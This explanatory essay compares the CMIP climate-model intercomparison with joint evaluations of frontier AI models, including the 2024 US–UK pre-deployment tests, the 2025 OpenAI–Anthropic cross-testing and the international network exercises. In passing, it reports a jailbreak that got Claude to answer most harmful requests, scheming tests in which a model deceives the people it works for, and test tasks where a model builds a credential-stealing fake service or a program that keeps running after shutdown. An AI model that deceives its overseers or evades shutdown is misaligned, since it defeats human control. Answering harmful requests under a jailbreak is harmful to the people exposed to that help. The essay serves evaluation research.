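# Joint Evaluations of Frontier AI Compared with the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)

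## How CMIP compares climate models

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is an international programme in which climate modelling centres run the same experiments on their models and put the results in a public archive. By its own account, CMIP was founded in 1995 by a working group of the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates climate research between countries. A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. In a "coupled" model, these parts affect one another. For example, a warmer ocean heats the air above it, and the changed winds then move the water. Dozens of centres build such models, and no two give quite the same results. CMIP lets scientists find out how much the results differ and why.

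People who test AI face a similar problem. Several companies sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Government institutes, universities and private firms test these models with different tasks under different conditions, and they publish different amounts of what they find. CMIP is a useful standard for judging their efforts because it combines common experiments, neutral governance, archived outputs and regular assessment cycles. It is also an imperfect standard, and anyone who plans to copy it should first consider its critics' objections.

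### From AMIP to CMIP7

Until the late 1980s, usually only a climate model's builders and their close collaborators analysed it. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) traces the change in this practice to a few small projects. In one of them, FANGIO, scientists imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 versions of atmospheric models. The strength of the climate response differed between models, mainly because of clouds.

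The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) followed in 1989. Every group simulated 1979 to 1988 with the same observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, the same strength of sunlight and the same carbon dioxide concentration (345 parts per million). A new programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California supplied computer time and stored the output. For many groups, this was the first chance to simulate more than one year. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) reports that 31 groups, almost the whole field, had taken part by 1995.

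AMIP had an obvious limit. If the experiment prescribes the temperature of the ocean, the model cannot show how the planet warms. CMIP applied the same method to coupled models and then kept growing, as these figures from Durack and colleagues show (a petabyte is a million gigabytes):

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1 | about 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | about 1 gigabyte |
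| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | about 500 gigabytes |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 39 terabytes |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 1.5 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | over 16 petabytes |

There was no formal CMIP4. The organisers skipped the number so that CMIP5 would match the fifth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The two organisations are separate, but each phase of CMIP has supplied simulations for an IPCC report, so the timing of the phases follows that of the reports.

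Starting with CMIP3, any student or researcher in the world could download the archived outputs. In earlier phases, only a few groups could access them, usually after registering a project.

CMIP7 is now under way. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data. CMIP (2026) told modelling groups on 4 June that the archive was ready to take their output. According to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), the first runs of the new scenarios took place in the spring, and initial results are due later in the year.

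### Who does what

The CMIP Panel, a committee of scientists, writes the protocol, which specifies the experiments to run and the starting point and number of simulated years for each. A sister panel looks after data standards and the archive. Major decisions also go to the Working Group on Coupled Modelling, whose members represent the modelling centres.

Other scientists prepare the input data on greenhouse gases, sunlight, volcanic eruptions and changes in land use. Climate researchers call these inputs "forcings" because they push the climate from outside. CMIP recommends that every centre use the same files. Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) note in *Systematic benchmarking of climate models* that even small differences in forcing can alter a simulation considerably. If two centres used different volcanic data, part of the difference between their results would come from the data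 rather than the models.

The centres then run their own models. They convert the output into a common file format, with standard names and units, and publish it through the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of data centres on several continents. AIMIP, a newer comparison of climate models built with AI, has adopted the same format.

CMIP fixes the inputs, the experiment and the format of the output, but leaves the model itself to each centre. Before an experiment starts, a centre has to "spin up" its model by running it until the simulated climate settles down, and CMIP7 sets no specific requirement for how to do this. Centres also decide how to adjust uncertain parameters and how many times to repeat a run.

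### The CMIP7 design

The mandatory part of CMIP is a small set of experiments with the name DECK, for "Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima" (*Klima* is German for climate). The organisers call it the "entry card": a centre that wants its model in CMIP has to run it. CMIP lists the experiments for phase 7 on its website. In plain terms they are:

- a control run under the constant conditions of 1850 (piControl);
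- a run in which carbon dioxide jumps at once to four times its pre-industrial level and stays there (abrupt-4xCO2);
- a run in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year (1pctCO2);
- a simulation of the real past, from 1850 to the end of 2021 (historical);
- the old atmosphere-only AMIP experiment (amip);
- three short atmosphere-only runs that measure how strongly the forcings act in each model (piClim-control, piClim-anthro and piClim-4xCO2).

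Models that simulate the carbon cycle also have versions of the control and historical runs in which they take carbon dioxide emissions as input and calculate the concentration themselves.

Little of this is new, since the AMIP experiment dates from 1989 and the 1% experiment from CMIP2. The panel chose experiments that centres tend to run anyway while developing a model, which limits the extra work and lets a centre compare its new version with its old one. The DECK was a response to complaints that CMIP's phases lacked continuity. In a 2025 comment on *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, the climate scientist Bjorn Stevens recalls suggesting the name DECK. A colleague had pictured CMIP6 as a sailing ship with the separate research projects as its sails, and Stevens proposed a deck to hold the masts.

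Everything beyond the DECK is voluntary, but it hardly seemed so in CMIP6, when 22 endorsed projects with hundreds of experiments shared one timetable and many centres hurried to finish before the IPCC's deadline. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how CMIP has responded. Some 40 community projects, on subjects such as clouds or past climates, now work at their own pace. From their experiments CMIP has picked a short list, the Assessment Fast Track, whose results should be ready in time for the next IPCC report. The listed experiments are all optional, and they include scenarios of future emissions and experiments that isolate one cause of warming at a time. A task team proposed the list in September 2023, modelling centres and the wider community commented in two rounds, and the working group endorsed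 the result in March 2024.

CMIP also specifies what data the centres should save. This "data request" starts from 132 widely used baseline variables, such as temperature, rainfall and wind. Groups with 106 authors from 25 countries worked out the rest. Each centre must also supply a standard description of its model, because users had complained about having to piece one together from papers, websites and databases.

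Since 2020 CMIP has also had an international project office, which the World Climate Research Programme secured and the European Space Agency hosts. Its full-time staff coordinate the panels and task teams and record what these groups discuss and decide.

### A worked example: climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, is probably the best-known number drawn from CMIP. Scientists calculate it from two DECK experiments, abrupt-4xCO2 and the control run.

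When carbon dioxide quadruples overnight, the planet suddenly loses less energy to space than it receives from the sun. The surface warms, a warmer planet radiates more, and the imbalance shrinks. A simple equation describes this:

N = F + λT

N is the energy imbalance at the top of the atmosphere, in watts per square metre. T is the warming so far. F is the forcing, the imbalance before the surface has warmed. The feedback parameter λ (lambda) is the change in the imbalance per degree of warming, and it is negative in a stable climate.

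In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (2020), Zelinka, Myers and colleagues applied the standard method to every CMIP6 model with the necessary output. For each of the 150 simulated years, they took the global averages of N and T, after subtracting the control run to remove any drift. They plotted each year as a point, with warming (T) on the horizontal axis and imbalance (N) on the vertical axis, and fitted a straight line. The line crosses T = 0 at F, and its slope is λ. Where the line reaches N = 0, the planet is back in balance, and T at that point is the full warming for a quadrupling. Half of that warming is the climate sensitivity, because a quadrupling is two doublings and each doubling adds roughly the same forcing.

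The *Supporting Information* to the paper gives the numbers for each model. In the Canadian model CanESM5, the forcing is 3.68 watts per square metre for one doubling, hence 7.36 for a quadrupling, and λ is −0.65:

0 = 7.36 − 0.65T, so T = 11.3 degrees, and half of that is 5.7.

(The published value is 5.64; the small difference comes from rounding.) For the Russian model INM-CM4-8, the forcing is 2.70 per doubling and λ is −1.48:

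0 = 5.40 − 1.48T, so T = 3.6 degrees, and half of that is 1.8.

Under the same quadrupling of carbon dioxide, CanESM5 warms about three times as much as INM-CM4-8. Its forcing is about 1.4 times as large and its λ is weaker by a factor of about 2.3, and in the equation these factors multiply to roughly three. Most of the gap therefore comes from the feedbacks. Clouds stand out among the parts of λ given in the same list. They add 0.80 watts per square metre for each degree of warming in CanESM5 and take away 0.13 in INM-CM4-8. That difference is larger than the whole difference in λ because other feedbacks partly offset it.

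In many models, λ weakens as the planet warms, so the points do not lie on a straight line and the method gives too low a figure from 150 years of data. CMIP7 therefore recommends that centres extend the experiment to 300 years.

These two models mark the ends of the CMIP6 range, 1.8 to 5.6 degrees. The CMIP5 range was 2.1 to 4.7. In *Context for interpreting equilibrium climate sensitivity and transient climate response*, Meehl, Senior and colleagues (2020) call the new range the largest of any generation of models since the 1990s. Climate scientists learned several things from this spread that no single centre could have found out alone, even though a wider range looks like failure after a quarter of a century of joint work.

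Average climate sensitivity rose from 3.3 degrees in the older models to 3.9 in the newer ones. The rise was not statistically significant, but the widening of the spread between models was. Zelinka and colleagues, eight people at three institutions, analysed 27 models from 19 centres and found that most of the rise came from low clouds outside the tropics. In the newer models, these clouds shrink and thin out more as the planet warms, so they reflect less sunlight. The team could identify this cause because the archive held radiation and cloud data as well as temperatures, and each model's sensitivity alone would not have revealed it.

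The spread also showed that newer models are not necessarily more trustworthy. CLEX (2021), an Australian research centre for climate extremes, compared the CMIP6 models with other scientists' estimate that the real climate's sensitivity is likely between 2.6 and 3.9 degrees. Seventeen models were above this range and five were below it. Some of the models above the range also simulated more warming over the past century than thermometers recorded. Partly for this reason, the IPCC stopped relying on the models' spread alone in its sixth report and combined the models with observations and other evidence.

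A third lesson is that shared components are a poor guide to how models behave, and the only way to know how a model responds is to run the experiment. The American model CESM2 and the Norwegian NorESM2 have nearly the same atmospheric component, yet Dunne and colleagues report sensitivities of 5.2 degrees for CESM2 and 2.5 degrees for a version of NorESM2.

### The four features and the limits of CMIP

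A common experiment is a test that every compared model undergoes, with the same tasks, conditions and scoring. The DECK is one, though it has a fixed list of outputs instead of a score. Neutral governance means that a body no tested party controls sets the rules and decides on access and publication. Archived outputs are the models' stored responses, which people who did not run the test can reanalyze. A regular assessment cycle is a planned series of rounds that repeat the same core tests, so that people can compare results between rounds.

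The people who design CMIP have ties to the institutions that build climate models. John Dunne, lead author on the CMIP7 design, works at an American government laboratory that builds them, and Helene Hewitt, the second author, is supported by the British Met Office, which also does. CMIP stays neutral because many modelling centres take part, none of them controls the panel, and all the arguments about the protocol end in a public document. An AI version with three or four dominant companies on the panel would not have the same protection.

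CMIP does not pass or fail models. Hassler and colleagues write that benchmarking in this field "is not about ranking models or finding the 'best' model". Users need to know which model suits which purpose, since a model that simulates Indian rainfall well may simulate sea ice poorly. The designers of CMIP7 considered selecting the better models in advance to save computing time, but decided against it. Nobody can tell how a model will respond before running it, and adding criteria shrinks the differences between models and makes any ranking more arbitrary. The IPCC and other users judge the models afterwards. People often want to use an AI test to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but CMIP has never had to support a yes-or-no decision of that kind.

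CMIP also lacks structural funding. The project office has paid staff, but the modelling centres, the forcing providers and the people who maintain the archive depend on national research grants with varying priorities. Dunne and colleagues add that the modelling centres bear most of the cost, while much of the credit goes to those who analyse the data. Compliance with data standards also suffers. In CMIP6, every centre agreed to deliver its files in the prescribed format, but not all managed to, and even trivial deviations prevented the fully automatic evaluation that the organisers had planned. They are trying again in CMIP7 with new software, the Rapid Evaluation Framework, which compares model output with observations.

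A deeper objection is that nobody designed the set of models in CMIP to cover the real uncertainty. It contains the models whose makers chose to take part, which Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier critics, call an "ensemble of opportunity". The models share code and ideas, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues also argue that open data have split the field into people who build models and people who download results. Of the 280 papers using CMIP5 that they looked at, 98 tried to explain the models' behaviour, but none examined in detail the formulas that represent small-scale processes such as clouds.

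In his comment, Stevens doubts that the later phases were worthwhile. He thinks scientists had learned most of what they could from CMIP by CMIP3, and that the growing routine of simulations now takes time from freer research. He points out that some of the greatest progress on climate sensitivity came from work that did not use model output. This criticism is fair, and the cloud result only partly answers it. Scientists could use the archive to explain why CMIP6 models had become more sensitive, but they needed evidence from outside CMIP to determine whether the real climate was that sensitive.

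### How testers evaluate an AI model

Most tests of an AI model start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be exam questions, faults in a computer program or a practice network to break into. The headline result is usually an average, such as 62% of tasks solved. It is calculated from item-level results, which record how each model did on each task, and those results come from scoring the models' responses. The responses correspond to the temperature and cloud data in CMIP's archive. A reader who has only the average lacks this underlying data, like a climate scientist who has only a table of the models' climate sensitivities.

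A model's score depends heavily on how the tester runs it, especially on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and repeated steps during a test. A model that has to answer in one go may fail a programming task that it would solve if it could run its code, read the error message and try again. The same model can also give different answers to the same question, so some testers report Pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a one-in-five chance on every task and its attempts are independent, its Pass@1 is 20% and its Pass@10 is about 89%. Both figures are correct, but a table that set one company's Pass@1 beside another's Pass@10 would not show which model did better. Testers can't interpret a difference in results unless the scaffold, the number of attempts and the amount of computing are the same, just as climate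 scientists can't unless their models use the same forcing files.

Climate modelling has no counterpart to safeguards, the measures AI developers use to try to keep a model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. Testers therefore have to decide whether they are measuring what the model can do or how well its safeguards work. To find out whether a model could help make a weapon, they need a version with the safeguards off, because a model that refuses to help gets the same score as one that is unable to. Testing the safeguards themselves requires the version that the public will get.

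An outside tester needs more access than a customer's account provides. Depending on the question, useful access includes a version of the model without safeguards, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, permission to send very many requests, and some knowledge of how the developer trained and tested the model. For a pre-deployment test, which an outside body runs before release, the tester needs all of this early enough for the results to matter.

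CMIP avoids nearly all of these difficulties because climate centres run the tests on their own models and computers, then submit the output. AI testers usually need the developer to give them access to the model, although anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download. A climate centre has little to gain from cheating on abrupt-4xCO2, which has no right answer and is not scored, and anyone who doubts the result can check the files. An AI developer's tests of its own model carry less weight because a high score or a clean safety test helps sell the product. But testers who rely on the developer for access also depend on it for when they can test, which version they get, how long they have and often whether they can publish.

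## Common experiments and the joint US–UK pre-deployment tests

In a common experiment, only the model changes from one result to the next. AI testers who want to compare models, or to combine their results with someone else's, have to fix:

- the tasks, down to the version, since testers often repair or drop faulty tasks between rounds;
- the scaffold, including its prompts and tools;
- the number of attempts at each task;
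- the budget for each attempt, such as a limit on steps, time or money;
- the scoring, including any AI model that grades the answers;
- the exact version of each model, since a developer may keep changing it until the day of release.

No common experiment fixes every condition, and even CMIP lets each climate centre decide how to spin up its model. The choices left open matter only if they could explain the difference in results.

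A joint test is not necessarily a common experiment, because two testers can get access to the same model in the same weeks, discuss their findings and publish a single report while running entirely different tests. Using the same kind of benchmark isn't enough either, because two sets of hacking puzzles can differ so much in difficulty that 60% on one is a worse result than 40% on the other.

The best-documented example is from late 2024, when the American and British governments' AI institutes tested two models together before release. The British institute, UK AISI, was called the AI Safety Institute at the time and is now the AI Security Institute. The American institute, US AISI, is part of the standards agency NIST. It became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

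### Two models, two sets of tests

The first model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI had access to it for a limited period beforehand, gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published a joint report in November. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second report, on OpenAI's o1. This is how they divided the work:

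| Domain | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench: five of its eight sets of multiple-choice questions | Results not published |
| Hacking | Cybench: 40 public tasks | 47 tasks, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench: improving machine-learning programs | Groups of tasks in programming, machine learning and general reasoning |
| Safeguards (Claude only) | Harmful requests from HarmBench, with four attacks | HarmBench and three other sets of requests or questions, with four attacks |

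HarmBench is the only benchmark in both columns. US AISI and UK AISI's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, accurately describes the institutes' evaluations as "separate but complementary tests".

Both institutes also tested models already on the market to see how much the new model added. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its previous version, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, OpenAI's o1-preview. For o1, they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison models.

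In biology, US AISI found Claude well below human experts on most question sets. It matched them at reading tables and slightly surpassed them on DNA and protein sequences once it had software tools. In hacking, Claude solved 32.5% of the Cybench tasks, while the best reference model solved 35%. UK AISI sorted its own hacking tasks by the skill they seemed to require. Claude solved 90% of those at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and 36% of those at the level of an "apprentice" with one to three years in the profession. Before the upgrade, Claude solved 82% and 29%. The upgraded model also scored higher than the best reference model on UK AISI's general reasoning tasks (47% against 35%) and about the same in software engineering (66% against 64%).

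The o1 results were more mixed. On MLAgentBench, where 0% is the unimproved program and 100% is the best human result, o1 scored 48% and the best reference model 49%. UK AISI found o1 weaker than Claude at software engineering (50% against 67%) and about level with o1-preview in general reasoning (57% against 58%). In biology, o1 fell short of human experts on every type of question except those about tables. On questions about cloning DNA, it did worse than the experts with one answer per question but matched them when US AISI took its most frequent answer out of 20.

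### Fitting the scaffold to the model

In both tests, staff first ran a set of practice tasks, read through the results and adjusted the prompts and the test environment where something had gone wrong. Then they ran the full set. The early version of o1 they had received made errors when it called tools or formatted its output, and some problems remained after the full run. Staff went back to the practice tasks, made further changes and ran everything again. Their changes included new prompts and simple mechanisms that let the model recover from an error. They still thought that a version of o1 better adapted to tools might score higher on many of the tests.

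This is sensible for a pre-deployment test, because a tester who wants to know how much harm a model could do should remove obstacles that any determined user would soon remove. But fitting the scaffold more closely to one model makes comparisons with other models less meaningful. In the Claude test, the institutes tuned their scaffolds mainly for the two versions of Claude to avoid missing a dangerous jump in ability, and they acknowledged that this could produce "arbitrary performance differences between models".

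A fixed scaffold favours whichever model happens to suit it. CMIP partly addresses this kind of problem by fixing the forcing files and leaving the model to each centre. AI testers could report two scores for each model, one with a standard scaffold for comparing models and one with the best scaffold they could build in the time available for judging risk. This would require more runs during a short period of access, and the institutes were already short of time in 2024.

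In both reports, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their comparison of models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". The main reasons they gave were that a scaffold may suit some models better than others and that the tests mostly did not control for cost. Every model had the same number of attempts and messages, even though the price of a message varies between models. They added that their error bars do not cover changes in the scaffold. The true uncertainty about o1 is therefore larger than the published figures.

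### A near miss on HarmBench

The institutes came closest to a common experiment when they tested the safeguards of the same version of Claude. Both took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and used the same three categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and other illegal activities. Both also used a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, which UK AISI had developed against the previous version of Claude.

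The two institutes then scored the answers differently. UK AISI had an AI model mark each answer as compliant or not. With this attack, Claude complied with 77.8% of the requests on a single attempt and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. US AISI had a version of Claude without safeguards grade each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. For each of the four attacks, including this one, at least half the answers scored 4 or 5.

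The US AISI and UK AISI report doesn't give enough information to tell whether these results agree. An answer can comply with a harmful request and still be of little use, so 78% compliance is consistent with many distributions of helpfulness. Each institute checked its own grader. UK AISI's staff reviewed at least 80 of the answers marked as compliant and agreed with the grader more than 90% of the time. US AISI compared its grader's marks with staff marks on 50 answers, and they were identical in 32 cases and within one point in 47. The institutes could have learned how the two scales relate, without further access to Claude, by exchanging their stored answers and running both graders on all of them.

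### Working through the o1 hacking results

Each Cybench task comes from a hacking competition and requires the player to find a "flag", a string of text hidden in a computer system. US AISI gave every model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and reported Pass@10, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. o1 solved 18 tasks, or 45%. The best reference models, the upgraded Claude and o1-preview, each solved 14, or 35%.

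How much does a lead of ten points mean? Another 40 tasks of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, US AISI and UK AISI calculate it in a way that comes to:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or 8.0 points, for o1 and 7.6 points for the reference models. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points. The gap is ten points, so on this calculation it could easily be due to chance.

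But the scores are not independent, because all the models faced the same 40 tasks. An easier selection would have raised every score and left the gap about the same. Item-level results make it possible to account for this by comparing the models task by task. US AISI published them for Cybench, and they show that o1 solved all 14 tasks that either of the best reference models solved, plus four more. The difference between o1 and a top-scoring reference model is therefore 1 on four tasks and 0 on the other 36. The average difference is still ten points, but its standard error is now √(0.10 × 0.90 / 39), or about 5 points. The gap is now about two standard errors, up from less than one when the scores were treated as independent.

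Four tasks are still not many. If the two models were equally good and a coin toss decided each task on which they differed, one or the other would win all four one time in eight. o1 solved three tasks that no reference model did, all about cryptography. It solved one of them in all ten attempts and another only once. The Cybench results are decent evidence that o1 was better at cryptographic puzzles, but weak evidence that it was better at hacking in general.

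UK AISI's results instead favor the upgraded Claude. On tasks at the level of a technical non-expert, Claude's Pass@10 was 90% and o1's was 79%. For the next level of difficulty, the report's summary gives a tie at 46%, but its detailed section gives 36% for o1 and 46% for Claude. The detailed section lists 13 tasks at this level. Six out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number out of 13 comes to 36%. Five out of 14 does, and the Claude report a month earlier listed 14 tasks at this level. One of the figures is probably a mistake or based on a slightly different set of tasks, so the tie is doubtful.

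Adding up the results doesn't settle which model did better, because the totals depend on how many tasks each institute had. If the easier level still had 29 tasks, as in November, and we accept the tie, o1 solved 47 of 82 tasks (18 + 23 + 6) and Claude solved 46 (14 + 26 + 6). At the same success rates, Claude would have led 39 to 38 with half as many Cybench tasks, and o1 would have led by five with twice as many.

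No choice of weights can fix this, because the two sets have no common scale of difficulty. Cybench measures difficulty by how long the first human team needed for each task, whereas UK AISI relies on expert reviewers' judgement. The test conditions also differed. Both institutes started from the same simple loop, in which the model proposes a command and the scaffold runs it and returns the result, but each then adjusted its version on its own practice tasks. UK AISI also deliberately gave the model very little information about each task.

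The disagreement has at least three possible explanations. o1 may have been good at the cryptography in Cybench and no better than Claude elsewhere. Its trouble with tools may have lowered its score more in UK AISI's set-up. The disagreement may also be due to chance, since UK AISI's 11-point gap is also only about one standard error if the scores are treated as independent. If both institutes had run even ten of the same tasks, they could have begun to separate the effect of the tester from the effect of the tasks. UK AISI did not publish its hacking results task by task, so outsiders cannot pair them as they can US AISI's.

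### The same model a month later

The upgraded Claude appears in both reports, first as the model under test and then as a reference model. Its scores did not stay the same:

| Test | November | December | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | Scaffold adapted for o1 |
| UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 46% | 14 tasks, then 13 |
| MLAgentBench, average score | 57% | 49% | Five attempts of up to 60 messages, then ten of up to 100; new limit on tool time; one task fewer in the results |
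| UK AISI's software engineering tasks | 66% | 67% | One group of tasks added and another enlarged |

The institutes tested a pre-release version in November, so the model itself may have changed slightly. The previous version of Claude had been on the market since June, so such a change cannot explain why its average fell from 44% to 30% on the eight MLAgentBench tasks that appear in both sets of results. Part of the fall may be chance, because there were so few tasks. But the December rules stopped an attempt after 120 minutes of tool use, and this model had averaged 89 minutes in November, so the new limit probably cut some attempts short.

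The last row of the table is the most deceptive, because the tasks changed while the score hardly did. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that UK AISI had repeated its measurement and confirmed it. Between the two reports, UK AISI enlarged a group of tasks with faulty tools from 197 variants to 1,000 and added a group in which the model must write a program that keeps working after the model is shut down. On the six groups that appear in both reports, Claude's average rose from 66% to 75%. The largest rise, from 20% to 60%, was on building a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals users' access keys. But Claude succeeded in only 21% of its attempts at the new group, which brought the overall average back down to 67%.

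### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The next prominent joint exercise involved no government. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results in August. They focused more on how the models tend to behave, such as whether they deceive users or help with crimes, than on what the models can do. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests.

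OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results alongside those of four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It gave all six models the same tasks, as a common experiment would, but wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and its account of the tests gives good reasons for this caution.

Identical tasks are not quite enough for a common experiment. The people who choose the tasks must also not have tailored them to the strengths or weaknesses of some of the models being compared. In one test, a user tries to talk the model out of following a developer's instructions. People at OpenAI had worked out the user's lines by attacking particular OpenAI models, and the company then replayed the same lines to Claude. Claude did better than o3, as one would expect if the attackers had searched for weak points in OpenAI's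 models and never in Claude. The same problem affects OpenAI's tests for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving the people it works for. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models, but it had developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller models.

Grading was also a problem in OpenAI's jailbreak test, which disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The automatic grader gave o3 and o4-mini slightly higher marks than the two Claude models. Staff could check these marks only because OpenAI had stored the answers. After reading the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to count a polite change of subject as a failure to refuse. It made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

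Finally, the two companies' products differ in ways that testers cannot standardise. OpenAI's models accept a separate layer of instructions from the developer, and Claude has no equivalent. In a test that required the model to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer, OpenAI left this layer out to make the comparison more direct, which also made the test less realistic for its customers. With the layer included, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose to more than 0.75.

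Anthropic had similar difficulties. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model did not work with the interface its testing tools support best. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, most of the company's scaffolds relied on plain text in a way that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models, and Claude models did much of the scoring.

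After the exercise, OpenAI called for more standardised scaffolding and named CAISI and UK AISI among the independent testers that could help. The suggestion is reasonable, although the two institutes had not standardised their tests with each other in 2024.

### The case for separate tests

Separate tests still have advantages, mainly broader coverage. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic argues that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for tests. Its tests of OpenAI's models included whistleblowing and what it called "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI found them valuable because they went beyond the areas it prioritises itself. Similarly, two institutes that ran the same 40 hacking tasks would have learned nothing about the skills those tasks leave out. UK AISI's private tasks were also less likely than public ones to have appeared, with their solutions, in a model's training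 data.

Separate tests can also check each other's results, and the tests of Claude's safeguards did so convincingly. US AISI and UK AISI used different graders and largely different attacks, and both found that an attacker could routinely get Claude to answer harmful requests. A finding is more trustworthy when two testers reach it by different methods than when they use the same one. These tests were not fully independent, because UK AISI had developed or modified two of US AISI's four attacks. Still, the effect was too large for any plausible difference in grading to hide.

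This works much less well for small effects. When the results of two separate tests differ by ten or twenty points, as they did for o1's hacking skills, they do not show which tester is right or whether there is a real disagreement. Separate tests are good at finding problems but measure their size poorly. Pre-deployment tests have to do both, because the people who use them want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than those already on the market, and often it will be only somewhat more dangerous.

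CMIP combines a small set of mandatory experiments, the DECK, with dozens of voluntary projects. The US and UK institutes could have done something similar in 2024 by comparing their methods on the reference models, which had been on the market for weeks or months. This would have met the strongest objection to common tests, which is that access to o1 was short and repeating the other institute's test would have left less time to find something new. Cybench is public, so UK AISI could have run GPT-4o on it at any time and compared its result with US AISI's. Both institutes would then have known, before they received o1, how much their results were likely to differ when they tested the same model.

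### Joint work since 2024

The o1 report appears to be the last joint pre-deployment report covering several domains that the two institutes have published, although in 2024 they announced plans for more exercises. Since then, new American agreements on access to models and a 2026 dispute over British access have changed the conditions for such work.

The two institutes have continued to work together in a narrower way. In 2026, UK AISI published a preliminary joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trails the leading American models. This finding ranks models, and the institutes had called their 2024 results unreliable for that purpose. Its reliability depends on how well they controlled the tasks, scaffold and budget for each model.

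## Comparing testers: the exercises of the international network

CMIP compares models by running the same experiment with each, whereas an interlaboratory comparison has several laboratories measure the same thing to find out how far their results agree. If five laboratories test water from one bottle for lead and report five different amounts, the differences come from the laboratories.

The joint tests of the international network of government AI institutes mainly compare testers and test conditions. They are easy to mistake for an early CMIP because both involve many institutions, shared tasks and a table of results. Readers can learn a good deal from the tests about how much a score depends on who measured it and how, but little about which model is better.

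A new field of measurement needs to compare its testers first. Suppose one institute gives model X 60% and another gives model Y 50%. If the two institutes would also have differed by ten points on the same model, the gap is not evidence that X is better than Y. Climate scientists could mostly skip this stage, because two people who calculate a global average temperature from the same output file should get the same number. AI testers have to write prompts, set limits and grade answers before they have a number to compare.

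The network's ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint exercises:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
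| Who ran the main tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; UK for hacking | Singapore; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four, under code letters |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, hacking | Fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | Ten | Nine |
| Judges of open-ended answers | None needed | One AI model, then humans | Two AI models and humans |

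### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. They knew that two of their three public benchmarks were probably too easy to separate the best models. They used them anyway, because they wanted to study the process of testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

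| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | SQuAD2.0 (reading), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

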